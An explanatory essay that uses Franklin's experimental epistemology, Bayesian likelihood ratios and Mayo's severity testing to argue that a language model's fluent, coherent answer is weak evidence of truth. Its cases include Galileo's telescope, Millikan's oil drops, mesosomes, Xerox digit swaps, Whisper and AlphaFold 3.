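# Why fluency and internal coherence do not show that a language model's answer is true

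## What does it mean to let a result argue for its own validity?

Scientists who report a surprising measurement have to show that it is not an error caused by their equipment. They usually do this with separate tests, such as recalibrating the instrument or having another laboratory repeat the work. Sometimes they instead argue from the measurement itself, saying that no fault in the equipment could have produced such orderly readings. Allan Franklin, a philosopher of science who has catalogued the ways physicists defend their findings, considers this a good argument.

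People often reason in much the same way about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They assume that an answer is unlikely to be wrong if it is well written, specific and free of contradiction. The argument can be sound for a telescope and still fail for a chatbot, because the two go wrong in different ways. Philosophers developed the argument for laboratory instruments, so this section discusses those first.

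### Artifacts

Physics World's *Avoiding artefacts* defines an artifact as something an instrument shows that has no counterpart in reality. Boyd mentions a famous example in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021). Physicists on the OPERA experiment timed the flight of neutrinos, which are very light particles, and their results seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. The team revised that interpretation after a disconnected cable was found in the apparatus.

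The plain definition is hard to apply. The anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen was doing fieldwork at a Princeton laboratory where two researchers spent months trying to convince reviewers that their main result was genuine. One reviewer called it an artifact, and the researchers replied that the reviewer had misunderstood what an artifact is. Dan-Cohen looked for a standard definition in the philosophy of science and found none, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *One researcher’s artifact is another’s result*, so she wrote one with the philosopher Carl Craver.

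Their account has a causal part and a pragmatic part. The causal part starts from the fact that a measurement needs a chain of causes running from the thing under study to the data. A fever, for example, warms the mercury in a thermometer, which makes the mercury rise. An artifact appears when some other cause interferes with the chain and shifts the data, so that the reading no longer tracks its target. Colaço (2024), in *When remediating one artifact results in another*, quotes their phrase for this, a "systematic deviation", and explains why it matters that the deviation is systematic. Random errors average out over many measurements, but an artifact recurs with every repetition because its cause is in the experimental arrangement, so more data from the same arrangement will not remove it.

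The pragmatic part of Craver and Dan-Cohen's account is that the researcher's interest decides which causal chain is the right one. Kidney stones, for example, make sparkles on a sonogram. An anatomist who wants to know what a kidney looks like has to treat the sparkles as artifacts, since real kidneys do not sparkle. A physician looking for stones treats the same sparkles, produced by the same physics, as the finding, because they show that something is scattering the sound waves.

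Feest (2022), in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, keeps both parts but defines the artifact as the conclusion of a bad inference, which researchers draw because they wrongly think their data are reliable. On this view, the artifact is the conclusion that kidneys sparkle rather than the sparkles themselves. Combining the two accounts gives a working definition of an artifact as a result that the apparatus or procedure produces and that someone mistakes for a feature of the thing studied.

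### Franklin's list

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes Franklin's strategies, and two from Ian Hacking, for showing that a result is not an artifact. Besides arguing from the results themselves, an experimenter can intervene on the object and observe the expected change, get the same result with a different kind of instrument, check that the apparatus reproduces known phenomena, or look for artifacts that should be present. The experimenter can also eliminate the plausible sources of error, explain the result with an independently well-supported theory, use an apparatus whose own theory is well supported, or show statistically that chance would rarely produce the result. None of these strategies, alone or in combination, guarantees that a result is valid, and physicists use as many as they conveniently can.

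Nearly all of these rely on something outside the result, such as a second microscope or a well-known spectrum. The argument from the results themselves needs only the result and some knowledge of how the apparatus fails. That makes it attractive to anyone who has only one instrument and cannot touch the object, which was roughly Galileo's position in 1610.

### Four lights beside Jupiter

On 7 January 1610 Galileo turned a new telescope on Jupiter and saw three small, bright stars beside it in a straight line, two to the east and one to the west. He took them for fixed stars. The next night all three stood to the west. Clouds hid the sky on the 9th. On the 10th he found only two, both to the east, and on the 11th he decided that three bodies were moving around Jupiter as Venus and Mercury move around the Sun. Two nights later he saw a fourth.

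His record, available in English on Project Gutenberg, continues like this for weeks, often with several entries a few hours apart. On 8 February the nearest moon was 80 arcseconds from the planet at the first hour of the night (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree) and 10 arcseconds away at the third. At the fourth hour it joined the planet and disappeared.

Few people could check any of this. *Replication or Monopoly* reports the historian Stillman Drake's remark that suitable telescopes were hard to come by in 1610, and even good astronomers had trouble corroborating the claims. Others would not try. Wootton writes in *Galileo's telescopes* that Cremonini, the highest-paid academic in Italy and a good friend of Galileo's, refused to look.

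The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that one might well believe such a primitive telescope would produce spurious spots of light. It is much harder to believe that the telescope would produce spots that move, go through eclipses and otherwise behave like a small planetary system.

The telescope did mislead Galileo. The notes to the University of Chicago Press translation of *Sidereus Nuncius*, the book in which he announced the moons, compare his first entries with where the moons really were. On 7 January two of them were so close together that he saw them as one. On the 8th the outermost moon was outside the telescope's small field of view. On the 10th he supposed that the missing moon was behind Jupiter, but the planet's glare had hidden it, and two others had again merged into a single point. A weak telescope blurs things and hides faint objects next to bright ones. Such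 faults can hide a moon for part of its orbit, but it is hard to see how they could create the appearance of an orbit that wasn't there.

Galileo did not argue in quite this way. Lawson (2002), in *What Does Galileo's Discovery of Jupiter's Moons Tell Us About the Process*, finds three hypotheses in Galileo's report: that the lights were fixed stars, that the astronomers had made a mistake, and that the lights were moons. None of these involves a fault in the lenses. The argument from the results themselves is a later reconstruction of why the observations deserved belief.

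Nor does every regularity in the record help. In a letter to the astronomer Johannes Kepler of 19 August 1610, which Famous Trials reproduces, Galileo complained about a man in Venice who had observed the lights several times and denied that they were planets, on the ground that they always appeared with Jupiter, now ahead of it and now behind. Galileo thought this laughable. Yet a stray reflection of a bright planet might also keep close to the planet. Staying near Jupiter is what one would expect of moons and of at least some optical ghosts, so it does little to tell them apart, whereas regular orbits are what one would expect only of moons. (Statisticians put a number on that difference, the likelihood ratio.)

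The most impressive regularity came later. Kepler's third law concerns bodies that circle the same centre. Take a body's mean distance from the centre, R, and the time it needs for one orbit, T; then R³ divided by T² comes out the same for all of them. With the modern distances and periods that NASA (2009) lists, the calculation for Jupiter's four large moons looks like this:

| Moon | R (km) | T (days) | R³/T² (km³ per day²) |
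|---|---|---|---|
| Io | 422,000 | 1.769 | 2.40 × 10¹⁶ |
| Europa | 671,000 | 3.551 | 2.40 × 10¹⁶ |
| Ganymede | 1,070,000 | 7.155 | 2.39 × 10¹⁶ |
| Callisto | 1,883,000 | 16.689 | 2.40 × 10¹⁶ |

The four values agree to within half a percent, even though Callisto's R³ and T² are each about 89 times Io's.

In 1610 Galileo had not yet worked out the periods of Jupiter's moons and called on other astronomers to determine them. He published his own in 1612, and the notes to *Sidereus Nuncius* describe them as virtually the same as the modern values. Kepler did not publish his third law until 1619, so nobody looking through the telescope in 1610 could have expected the lights to obey it, or adjusted the instrument until they did. Kepler had also found the law in the motions of the planets around the Sun, without using observations of Jupiter's moons.

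### The premise about malfunction

Franklin's other example is Robert Millikan's work on the charge of the electron, in which every one of more than a thousand changes of charge on oil drops was a small multiple of a single quantity. In both cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, the claim is that no "plausible malfunction of the apparatus, or background" could account for what the experimenter saw. (Background means signals from sources other than the one under study.)

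The whole argument rests on that premise, which is a claim about the telescope rather than the pattern in the data. Order in the data supports the result only because telescopes produce a different kind of picture when they malfunction, and anyone who wants to use the argument has to know that about telescopes.

The word "plausible" also matters in Franklin's argument. A sufficiently bizarre fault might mimic a planetary system, but the argument holds as long as nobody has a good reason to expect such a fault. University of Oxford's *The uses of the telescope, 1609-10* makes the stronger claim that only moons could explain the movements.

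This reasoning may be circular, a problem whose general form the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenters' regress. In his analysis, a correct result is one that comes from a properly working apparatus, and a properly working apparatus is one that gives correct results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, scientists escape this circle by negotiating within their community, influenced by careers and other interests, rather than by applying formal criteria.

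Collins's objection only partly defeats the argument from the results themselves. The argument relies on what people know about bad lenses, which they can learn by pointing a telescope at a distant tower and then walking over to the tower. It therefore does not have to assume that the moons are real to show that the telescope works. This reply is weaker when an instrument is new and its faults are not yet familiar, as in Collins's main case, the early attempts to detect gravitational waves with an apparatus that nobody had used for the purpose before.

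Suppose a clockmaker hid a tiny mechanical model of a planetary system inside a telescope, geared to follow Kepler's law. An observer would see lights that swing from side to side, vanish behind a disc and return on time, and R³/T² would be constant. The pattern would be as orderly as the one Galileo saw, but it would be worthless as evidence about Jupiter, because the telescope would produce it even when pointed at a wall.

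### Language models

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes the text so far, such as a question, and computes how probable each possible next word or part of a word is. It selects one, usually one of the more probable, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

The probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers inside the model, which developers set by training. The model predicts each next piece of text in an enormous quantity of existing writing, and after each round an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next piece more probable. Further training then makes the model more likely to produce answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Many current systems can also search the web or run a calculation before replying, but the model still composes the reply piece by piece.

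Language models sometimes make false statements in the same assertive form as true ones. These are called confabulations, though many people say "hallucinations" instead. Neurologists already used "confabulation" for patients who fill gaps in their memory with invented events, without meaning to deceive anyone. Applied to a model, the word describes the output and implies nothing about intentions.

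An answer is fluent if it is written in grammatical, idiomatic prose and in the register its subject calls for, so that an answer about contract law sounds like a lawyer and one about moons sounds like an astronomy textbook. It is internally coherent if its parts do not contradict one another and seem to support one another. Neither property depends on the world outside the text, so a novel can have both.

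Suppose that someone asks a model about the orbit of Callisto. Here are two invented answers:

> Callisto is the outermost of the four moons Galileo discovered. It orbits Jupiter every 16.7 days at a mean distance of about 1.88 million kilometres.

> Callisto is the outermost of the four moons that Galileo discovered. It circles Jupiter at a mean distance of about 1.50 million kilometres and completes an orbit every 11.9 days.

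The upper answer is true. The lower one gets both numbers wrong, but its grammar, tone and level of detail don't reveal the error. The wrong numbers are even consistent with each other. The cube of 1.50 million divided by the square of 11.9 is again about 2.4 × 10¹⁶, so the imaginary orbit obeys Kepler's third law around the real Jupiter. The same check strongly supports the figures for Galileo's moons, but a reader who applied it here would accept a false answer.

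Many false answers are less consistent than that and would fail such a check. But consistent false answers are easy to produce. Anyone who knows the law can calculate a matching period for any distance, and the law appears in many of the texts from which language models learn.

Craver and Dan-Cohen's account fits language models fairly well. The model is the apparatus, the answer is the data, and the target is the fact the person asked about. The wrong distance is an artifact because the process that generates the text produced it without any influence from Callisto. A researcher who studies how models err would call the same sentence a finding, as the physician does with the sparkles.

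To infer that an answer is true because it is fluent and coherent, a reader has to assume that no plausible malfunction would produce such an answer. Galileo could make this assumption about what he saw through his telescope because its malfunctions blurred or lost lights, and nobody would mistake a blur for a planetary system. The assumption holds for a language model only if its text looks different when it is wrong than when it is right.

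## When does a pattern in the data count as evidence against an artifact?

A pattern in the data counts as evidence against an artifact when an artifact would rarely produce the same pattern as a real effect. Probability theory makes this condition exact.

### Bayes' theorem

In *The Replication Problem* (2019), Franklin writes that he defended his strategies as rational by fitting them into a Bayesian approach. He did this with Colin Howson in *It Probably Is a Valid Experimental Result* (1988). Bayesians hold that people believe things to various degrees, that these degrees should obey the rules of probability, and that evidence should change those degrees in a definite way. In the chapter *Experimental results* (1990), Franklin treats the probabilities as subjective, reflecting scientists' judgments.

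The rule for changing them takes a few lines to derive. Let V stand for "the result is valid", A for "the result is an artifact" and E for the pattern in the data, and assume that either V or A is true. Write P(V|E) for the probability of V given E. The probability that V and E are both true is P(E) × P(V|E), but it is also P(V) × P(E|V). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(E) gives Bayes' theorem:

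P(V|E) = P(V) × P(E|V) / P(E)

The same steps give P(A|E). Dividing the formula for V by the formula for A removes P(E) and leaves the odds form:

P(V|E) / P(A|E) = P(V) / P(A) × P(E|V) / P(E|A)

The odds that the result is valid after seeing the pattern equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the pattern if the result is valid, divided by its probability if the result is an artifact. The pattern raises the odds if the ratio is above 1, lowers them if it is below 1, and leaves them unchanged if it is exactly 1, however striking the pattern looks.

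Suppose an astronomer in 1610 thinks it equally likely that the lights beside Jupiter are real moons and that the telescope creates them. Suppose also that the astronomer would see regular orbits with probability 0.9 if the moons are real, since clouds or glare might spoil the observations, and with probability 0.001 if the telescope is faulty. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. Seeing regular orbits therefore raises the odds that the moons are real from 1:1 to 900:1, and the probability from 0.5 to about 0.999.

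A more sceptical astronomer, who initially gave the moons a probability of only 0.01, would end at about 0.90. The conclusion would also hold if the 0.9 were much too high. If real moons would show the pattern with probability 0.09, the ratio would still be 90, and the first astronomer's belief would still reach 0.99. The conclusion depends mostly on the 0.001, which puts a number on Franklin's premise about malfunctions.

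### Faults nobody expects

That 0.001 is an average over all the telescope's possible faults, weighted by how likely each one is. A telescope with a clockwork planetary system inside would show the orbits about as reliably as real moons do. If one artifact in 10,000 came from such a telescope, the average would rise only to about 0.0011, and the likelihood ratio would still be above 800. If one artifact in ten did, the ratio would fall to about 10, and the astronomer's belief would be only 0.91.

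This is why Franklin can limit his premise to plausible malfunctions. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, quotes the statistician Barnard's remark that there is always a rival hypothesis on which "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". A Bayesian can give such a rival very little weight, but needs a reason to. Experimenters supply such reasons by checking for possible faults and ruling them out. Parker (2008), in *Franklin, Holmes, and the Epistemology of Computer Simulation*, argues that this strategy deserves a privileged place among Franklin's strategies, because even several of the others together may not be enough to justify belief in a result.

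The astronomer can get evidence from the telescope without knowing that it works. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, analyse an instrument that is either perfectly reliable or no better than a random device, when nobody knows which. In their example, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/2. An observable consequence has a probability of 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false. The instrument has an even chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one would report the consequence half the time regardless of the facts. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 5/8, compared with 3/4 if the instrument were known to be perfectly reliable.

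The probability in their formula depends on how often a worthless instrument would give a positive report. With the same even chance that the instrument is worthless, the probability rises to 0.745 if a worthless one would give a positive report only 1% of the time. That is almost as high as with a perfect instrument. If a worthless one always gave a positive report, the probability would reach only 0.58.

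In *Confirmation and Artefact Asymmetry*, Thébault and Okasha (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to Galileo, who had little idea how his telescope worked or whether it was reliable. They show that observations can be evidence even then, if the probability of an artifact when the apparatus isn't working properly meets certain conditions.

### Counting the muons that got away

The telescope numbers are made up, but experimenters can sometimes estimate how often an artifact would produce what they saw. Mayo (1996), in *The New Experimentalism and the Bayesian Way*, discusses an example from the historian Peter Galison. In the early 1970s, physicists were looking for neutral currents, interactions in which a neutrino strikes matter without producing a muon (a heavier relative of the electron). A group from Harvard, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Fermilab recorded 54 events without a muon and 56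 with one.

The 54 events looked like neutral currents, but the physicists worried that some were ordinary events whose muons had flown off at wide angles and missed the detector. They simulated the escaping muons on a computer and calculated that these would account for about 24 of the events. The other 30 put the result 5.1 standard deviations above what escaping muons would produce. A standard deviation measures ordinary random scatter, and results more than two standard deviations from the average are already uncommon, so escaping muons would practically never cause so large an excess.

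Mayo also considers what would have followed if the simulation had shown that escaping muons alone would produce 54 or more such events more often than not. Anyone who treated that many events as a sign of neutral currents would then find the sign more than half the time even if neutral currents did not exist. The photographs and the count would be the same, but they would no longer be grounds for ruling out the artifact. She adds that the actual analysis dealt with only one artifact, and that the physicists needed other experiments to exclude the rest.

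### Mayo's severity requirement

Mayo thinks Franklin's Bayesian interpretation of his strategies obscures why they work. The neutral-current researchers did not start by stating how strongly they believed in neutral currents and then update that number.

In the 2025 article, Mayo instead argues that data can support a claim only if they agree with it and the claim has passed a severe test, which is one it would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. In the telescope example, a search for regular orbits would expose false moons 99.9% of the time, so the claim that the moons are real passed a severe test.

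Severity describes how well a claim has been tested, not the probability that it is true. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) thinks this difference explains why experts so often disagree about reforming statistics.

Mayo (1997) replies to Howson, Franklin's co-author, who argued that methods like hers are mistaken. She relies on error probabilities, which measure how often a procedure would mislead people. These depend on results that the experimenter might have obtained but did not, whereas for a strict Bayesian only the result that occurred matters.

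Particle physics in the 1960s shows why the procedure used to find a pattern can matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physicists looked for new particles by searching graphs for bumps above a smooth background. They informally accepted a bump of three standard deviations, which has a 0.27% probability of occurring by chance in any one section of a graph. But they were plotting so many graphs each year that chance was likely to produce such a bump somewhere, so they raised the requirement to four standard deviations, or 0.0064%. A Bayesian can also allow for this by describing the evidence as "the best bump in a year's worth of graphs" instead of "this bump". Either way, the calculation has to include how the pattern was found.

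Mayo also objects that a likelihood ratio compares only two hypotheses, so a claim can easily get a high ratio because the alternative is poor. She takes an example from three defenders of Bayesian tests, in which one hypothesis is that 90% of swans are white and the other is that all swans are black. A single white swan refutes the second, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the first is infinite. Yet one white swan hardly tests whether the figure is 90% rather than 30% or 60%. For Mayo, a claim passes a severe test only if the test rules out all the ways the claim could be false.

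### A coherent answer from a language model

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions of some kind and gets 700 right. The base rate, which is the share of its answers to such questions that are true regardless of how they read, is then 0.70. Suppose also that 99% of the true answers and 97% of the false ones are internally coherent. These numbers are invented, and only measurements on real text can show how close they are to the true values.

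| | True | False | Total | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 693 | 291 | 984 | 70.4% |
| Incoherent | 7 | 9 | 16 | 44% |
| All answers | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 70% |

The likelihood ratio of coherence is 0.99 / 0.97, or about 1.02, so a reader who finds an answer coherent should raise their probability that it is true from 0.70 to 0.704.

Coherence is nearly useless as evidence here because most of the false answers are coherent too. Making the true answers more coherent would hardly help. If only half of the false answers were coherent, seeing a coherent answer would raise belief that it is true to 0.82. If only a tenth were, it would raise that belief to 0.96.

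Mayo's approach leads to the same conclusion. A coherence check would expose a false answer only 3% of the time, which makes it a test of very low severity, and Mayo (2004) holds in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* that passing such a test is a poor indication that a claim is correct. Her disagreement with the Bayesians also matters less here than in physics. Anyone with an answer key can count how often a chatbot is right, which isn't possible for theories like the one about neutral currents. In her 1996 chapter, she also exempts some statistical problems in which the starting probabilities cause little trouble.

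Her distinction between tested and probable claims is still useful. If a model gets 95% of a certain kind of question right, its next answer to such a question is probably true. That confidence comes from the model's record, so the reader could have it before reading the answer. Finding the answer coherent adds almost nothing to that confidence.

A coherent answer feels like strong evidence, possibly because readers compare it with the wrong alternative. A program that picked words at random would almost never produce a detailed, well-organised paragraph about contract law, so the likelihood ratio against that hypothesis is enormous. But this shows only that the program does not pick words at random. To judge whether the paragraph is true, a reader has to compare it with the false paragraphs that a language model writes when it is working normally.

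Selection can weaken the evidence further, as it did with the bumps. Suppose each of a model's false drafts has an independent one-in-two chance of being coherent. A program has the model write five drafts for each question and shows the user a coherent one if there is any. When all five drafts are false, the user will still see a coherent answer 97% of the time. Coherence in a single draft would be a fairly good sign that the draft was true, but it is a much weaker sign in the answer shown to the user, because the program selected for it.

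### Incoherence counts for more

In the table, 1% of the true answers and 3% of the false ones are incoherent, a likelihood ratio of 1/3. A reader who notices a contradiction should therefore lower their belief that the answer is true from 0.70 to 0.44. This makes incoherence a diagnostic feature, meaning one whose likelihood ratio differs clearly from 1, while coherence in the same set of answers is not diagnostic.

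A contradiction can change a reader's belief much more than its absence does because contradictions are rare. Before reading an answer, the reader gives it a 0.70 probability of being true. That probability must equal the average of the probabilities they could assign after reading, weighted by how often each case occurs. Here, the 1.6% of answers with a contradiction lower the probability by about 26 percentage points and the other 98.4% raise it by about 0.4 points, so the weighted changes cancel out.

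Coherence is therefore very weak evidence of truth. If a contradiction counts against an answer, the absence of one must count slightly in its favour. The less often false answers contradict themselves, the weaker this evidence is.

Many such small signs could in principle add up, because the likelihood ratios of independent signs multiply. But it would take about 35 independent signs, each with a ratio of 1.02, to double the odds that an answer is true. A confident tone, correct grammar and a clear structure are unlikely to be independent, because the same model tends to produce them together.

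Contradictions are also rare, which limits their use. Rejecting every incoherent answer in the table would remove 9 false answers and leave 291.

### Are more fluent systems more accurate?

A critic could object that a fluent answer is more likely to be true than a clumsy one. Early language models often wrote clumsily and got a lot wrong, and later models have improved on both.

Across systems, greater fluency can go with greater accuracy. Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions. System A writes fluently 99% of the time and is right 90% of the time. System B writes fluently 50% of the time and is right 40% of the time. Within each system, fluency has no connection with truth, so fluent answers are right exactly as often as clumsy ones.

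| | Fluent answers | True among them | Other answers | True among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 990 | 891 (90%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| System B | 500 | 200 (40%) | 500 | 200 (40%) |
| Both together | 1,490 | 1,091 (73%) | 510 | 209 (41%) |

Somebody who mixed all 2,000 answers and studied them without knowing their source would find that 73% of the fluent ones were true, against 41% of the rest. The likelihood ratio of fluency in the mixture is about 1.5, and the finding would be genuine. It arises because fluency helps predict which system wrote the answer. Two thirds of the fluent answers come from A, but only 2% of the non-fluent answers do.

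Once the reader knows the source of an answer, the quality of its prose gives no further evidence about whether it is true. An answer from B has a 40% chance of being true whether it is elegant or clumsy. People who ask a chatbot a question usually know which one they are using, so they should start from its base rate and ignore how well the answer is written. The pooled figure is useful only when the source is unknown, as with an anonymous web page.

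The same mistake is possible with a single system that writes more smoothly about some subjects than others. A model might write better prose about famous battles than obscure ones and also get more of the facts right. Its fluent answers would then be true more often overall. But someone who asks about an obscure battle already knows it is obscure, and if fluency is unrelated to truth among answers about obscure battles, a fluent answer should not reassure them.

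Even the pooled figure depends on the less accurate system writing badly. Suppose B's developers improve its prose until 99% of its answers are fluent, but it is still right only 40% of the time. In the mixture of A and B, 65% of both the fluent and the non-fluent answers would then be true.

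## Have instruments produced artifacts that looked like real results?

Instruments and laboratory procedures have produced artifacts that specialists accepted as real for years. How convincing an artifact looks depends on the process that produced it. Galileo's telescope blurred some moons and hid others, but it could not produce false orbits. Some methods of preparing specimens, however, produce orderly shapes that were not in the original specimen. Some newer machines fill gaps in their data with patterns taken from elsewhere, so their errors look like their correct output.

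### Millikan's oil drops

As in Galileo's case, the known faults of Robert Millikan's apparatus tended to spoil the pattern he found when he measured the electron's charge. Millikan (1911), in *The Isolation of an Ion, a Precision Measurement of Its Charge*, describes spraying fine drops of oil between two horizontal metal plates and watching a single drop through a telescope. With no voltage across the plates, the drop fell. When he applied nearly 8,000 volts, the electric field pulled it back up. Now and then the drop caught an ion (a charged molecule) from the air, which changed its charge and so how fast it rose. Millikan timed the falls and rises and calculated the charge from the two speeds.

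He kept one drop in view for four and a half hours. Near the end, the time it needed to rise one centimetre jumped from 71 seconds to 380, back to 71, down to 39, up to 71 and up to 380 again. Altogether he recorded thirteen different charges on this drop, all close to whole multiples of 4.917 (in units of 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units). Here are five of them:

| Multiple | Multiple × 4.917 | Measured charge |
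|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19.67 | 19.66 |
| 7 | 34.42 | 34.47 |
| 10 | 49.17 | 49.41 |
| 13 | 63.92 | 63.68 |
| 17 | 83.59 | 83.22 |

None of the thirteen was off by as much as half a percent. Evaporation, a draught or a falling voltage would change the drop's speed gradually or irregularly, and Millikan's record shows traces of such faults. The drop fell slightly more slowly over the hours because it was evaporating, and heat from the lamp probably stirred the air during the first ten readings. These faults scatter the charges between the multiples and make the pattern harder to see.

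The whole-number pattern was good evidence that charge comes in units, but it could not confirm the size of the unit. Millikan's 4.917 is about 2.4% above the modern value of 4.803, partly because he calculated it using Stokes's law, a formula for the drag on a sphere that is inaccurate for such small drops. That mistake multiplied every charge on the drop by the same factor, so the charges were still whole multiples of one unit. He later corrected for the drag, but a smaller error of the same kind remained. The American Institute of Physics puts it at 0.5%, and *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's explanation that Millikan had the wrong value for the viscosity of air.

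An experimenter can also create a pattern by throwing out whatever does not fit it. Millikan claimed that no change of charge ever broke the pattern in his work from December 1909 to May 1910. The only two notebooks he kept, which Caltech Library reproduces, cannot confirm or refute that claim because they run from October 1911 to April 1912. They record the measurements behind his 1913 paper, in which he wrote that he had not selected the drops and had included every one from sixty consecutive days. Yet SHiPS Resource Center's *Flirting with Fraud* counts 175 drops in the notebooks and only 58 in the paper.

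In *Subelectrons, Presuppositions, and the Millikan-Ehrenhaft Dispute* (1978), the historian Gerald Holton drew attention to Millikan's notebooks. Millikan worked out the charge as he went along and wrote comments beside the results, praising some and rejecting others. His rival Felix Ehrenhaft, doing similar experiments in Vienna, reported charges smaller than Millikan's unit. Franklin also went through the notebooks and wrote of the "disquieting notion" that Millikan had analysed his data selectively to support what he already believed.

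When Franklin recalculated Millikan's value for the electron's charge with omitted drops included, it hardly changed, although its statistical uncertainty grew. Goodstein's *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan* (2000) argues that Millikan had legitimate reasons for leaving drops out, since some runs were incomplete and very small or very large drops were hard to measure.

A rough calculation also suggests that leaving out drops could not have created the whole-number pattern. By keeping a third of his drops, Millikan could at most have tripled the share that fitted it. Suppose that charge could take any value, and that a drop carried five charges of roughly 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 units. The range within half a percent of 4 units covers 4% of the distance between whole numbers, and the range within half a percent of 8 units covers 8%. The chance that all five charges would fall within such ranges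 is 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.06 × 0.07 × 0.08, or less than one in a million. Tripling that chance would not have given him 58 such drops. To get the same effect by discarding single readings, he would have had to discard more than nine in ten.

### Mesosomes

Biologists mistook mesosomes, which were artifacts, for real structures in bacteria. An ordinary electron microscope needs a dry specimen in a vacuum, so from the 1950s microbiologists treated bacteria with chemicals that harden the cell, replaced the water with plastic and cut the result into very thin slices. The pictures often showed pockets of folded membrane attached to the cell membrane. Researchers named them mesosomes and suggested that they helped the cell divide or produce energy.

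In the 1970s, microbiologists increasingly froze the cells quickly instead of hardening them with chemicals first, and they found far fewer mesosomes or none. By the early 1980s, most had concluded that the chemical treatment caused the structures. The chemicals had disturbed real membrane, which readily forms layers and closed pockets, so the artifact looked much like structures that cells do contain. It also recurred across laboratories because they prepared their specimens in similar ways.

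Historians and philosophers disagree about how microbiologists decided that mesosomes were artifacts. Nicolas Rasmussen, in *Facts, Artifacts, and Mesosomes* (1993), argues that none of the general rules philosophers recommend decided it, including the rule that independent methods should agree. In his account, different techniques gave conflicting pictures, and microscopists changed their minds as their practices changed. Sylvia Culp, in *Defending Robustness* (1994), replies that agreement between methods did decide it, because the evidence against mesosomes came from a wider range of techniques that relied on different assumptions. Robert Hudson, in *Mesosomes* (1999), thinks that microbiologists asked which way of preparing a cell was reliable, rather than counting methods, and had specific reasons to distrust the one that produced mesosomes.

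Hudson's explanation is closest to Franklin's premise about malfunctions, because it depends on knowing what a particular preparation does to a cell. But on all three accounts, microbiologists needed more than tidy pictures.

### Machines that fill gaps

A bad photocopy used to be easy to recognise because its digits were faint or smudged. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel reported, in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, that some Xerox machines were replacing digits with different, perfectly sharp ones.

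The cause was a method of saving memory. The software cut a page into small images of characters, stored one image from each group that looked alike, and pasted it in wherever the others had appeared. If it matched a 6 with a stored 8, the copy showed a clear 8 in place of the 6. The wrong digit was as crisp as the others because it was an image of a real digit copied from elsewhere on the page.

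Kriesel had scanned a building plan on which three rooms had areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. In the scan all three were labelled 14.13, although the drawing showed rooms of different sizes. A column of prices would have contained no such clue. Xerox later released a software correction.

Whisper, a speech-to-text program that OpenAI released in 2022, fills gaps using patterns learned in training. Like a language model, it writes piece by piece, but its choice of words also depends on the recording. When the recording contains little speech, Whisper can produce a fluent sentence that nobody spoke, where a human typist would more likely write "inaudible".

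In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues reported 2023 tests of the transcription program Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that impairs language. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. In one, a remark about a boy and an umbrella continued with an account of killings. Invented passages were more common for speakers with aphasia, whose recordings contained longer pauses. The figures apply to the program as it was in 2023, but they show how gaps in the data can lead to complete sentences in the output.

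### AlphaFold 3

The designers of AlphaFold 3 described a similar problem in detail and took steps against it. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most of these chains fold into a definite shape that largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, a series of programs from Google DeepMind, predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. Some stretches of a protein, called disordered regions, keep moving and never settle into one shape, so a prediction that gives them a compact, definite fold is wrong.

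AlphaFold 2 usually drew disordered regions as long, loose ribbons. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025) compares them to barbed wire. The ribbons form wide loops, touch almost nothing else in the protein and are full of bond angles that real proteins rarely have. A biologist who saw them could ignore that part of the drawing.

Some of AlphaFold 2's errors were less obvious. The same survey found stretches of "pseudostructure", isolated and badly formed pieces that look a little like genuine folds. *Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) describes implausible helices of 100 to 300 amino acids that often received high confidence scores from the program. Even so, the ribbons were a useful warning in many disordered regions.

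In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) presented the next version, which also handles proteins bound to DNA, drugs and other molecules. They replaced the last stage of the program with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. During training, they shifted the atoms in known structures at random and had the network predict where the atoms belonged. Correcting small shifts mainly requires local chemistry, such as bond lengths and angles, while correcting large ones also requires reconstructing the overall arrangement. To predict a new structure, the program starts with atoms in random positions and removes the noise in steps, and different starting positions can lead to different structures.

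Abramson and colleagues point out that every structure made in this way has sharp local detail, even when the network is uncertain about the positions. The program produces one complete arrangement rather than an average of the possible ones.

A program that predicts die rolls by minimizing its average squared error will predict 3.5, which is obviously not a real roll. If it instead picks one of the possible results at random, it might predict 4, which looks like a real roll, but its predictions will be wrong five times out of six.

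In disordered regions, AlphaFold 3's generative design tended to produce compact, plausible-looking folds. Abramson and colleagues call these hallucinations and describe them as the biggest technical challenge of the generative approach. Their main remedy was to add structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for groups of proteins, to the training data. In these structures, disordered regions usually appeared as long, extended loops. AlphaFold 3 then predicted such loops more often, and the false folds became much less common.

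The loops are not accurate pictures either, because no single drawing can be right for a region that keeps moving. But a biologist can recognise them, so the team had in effect trained the program to show its uncertainty again.

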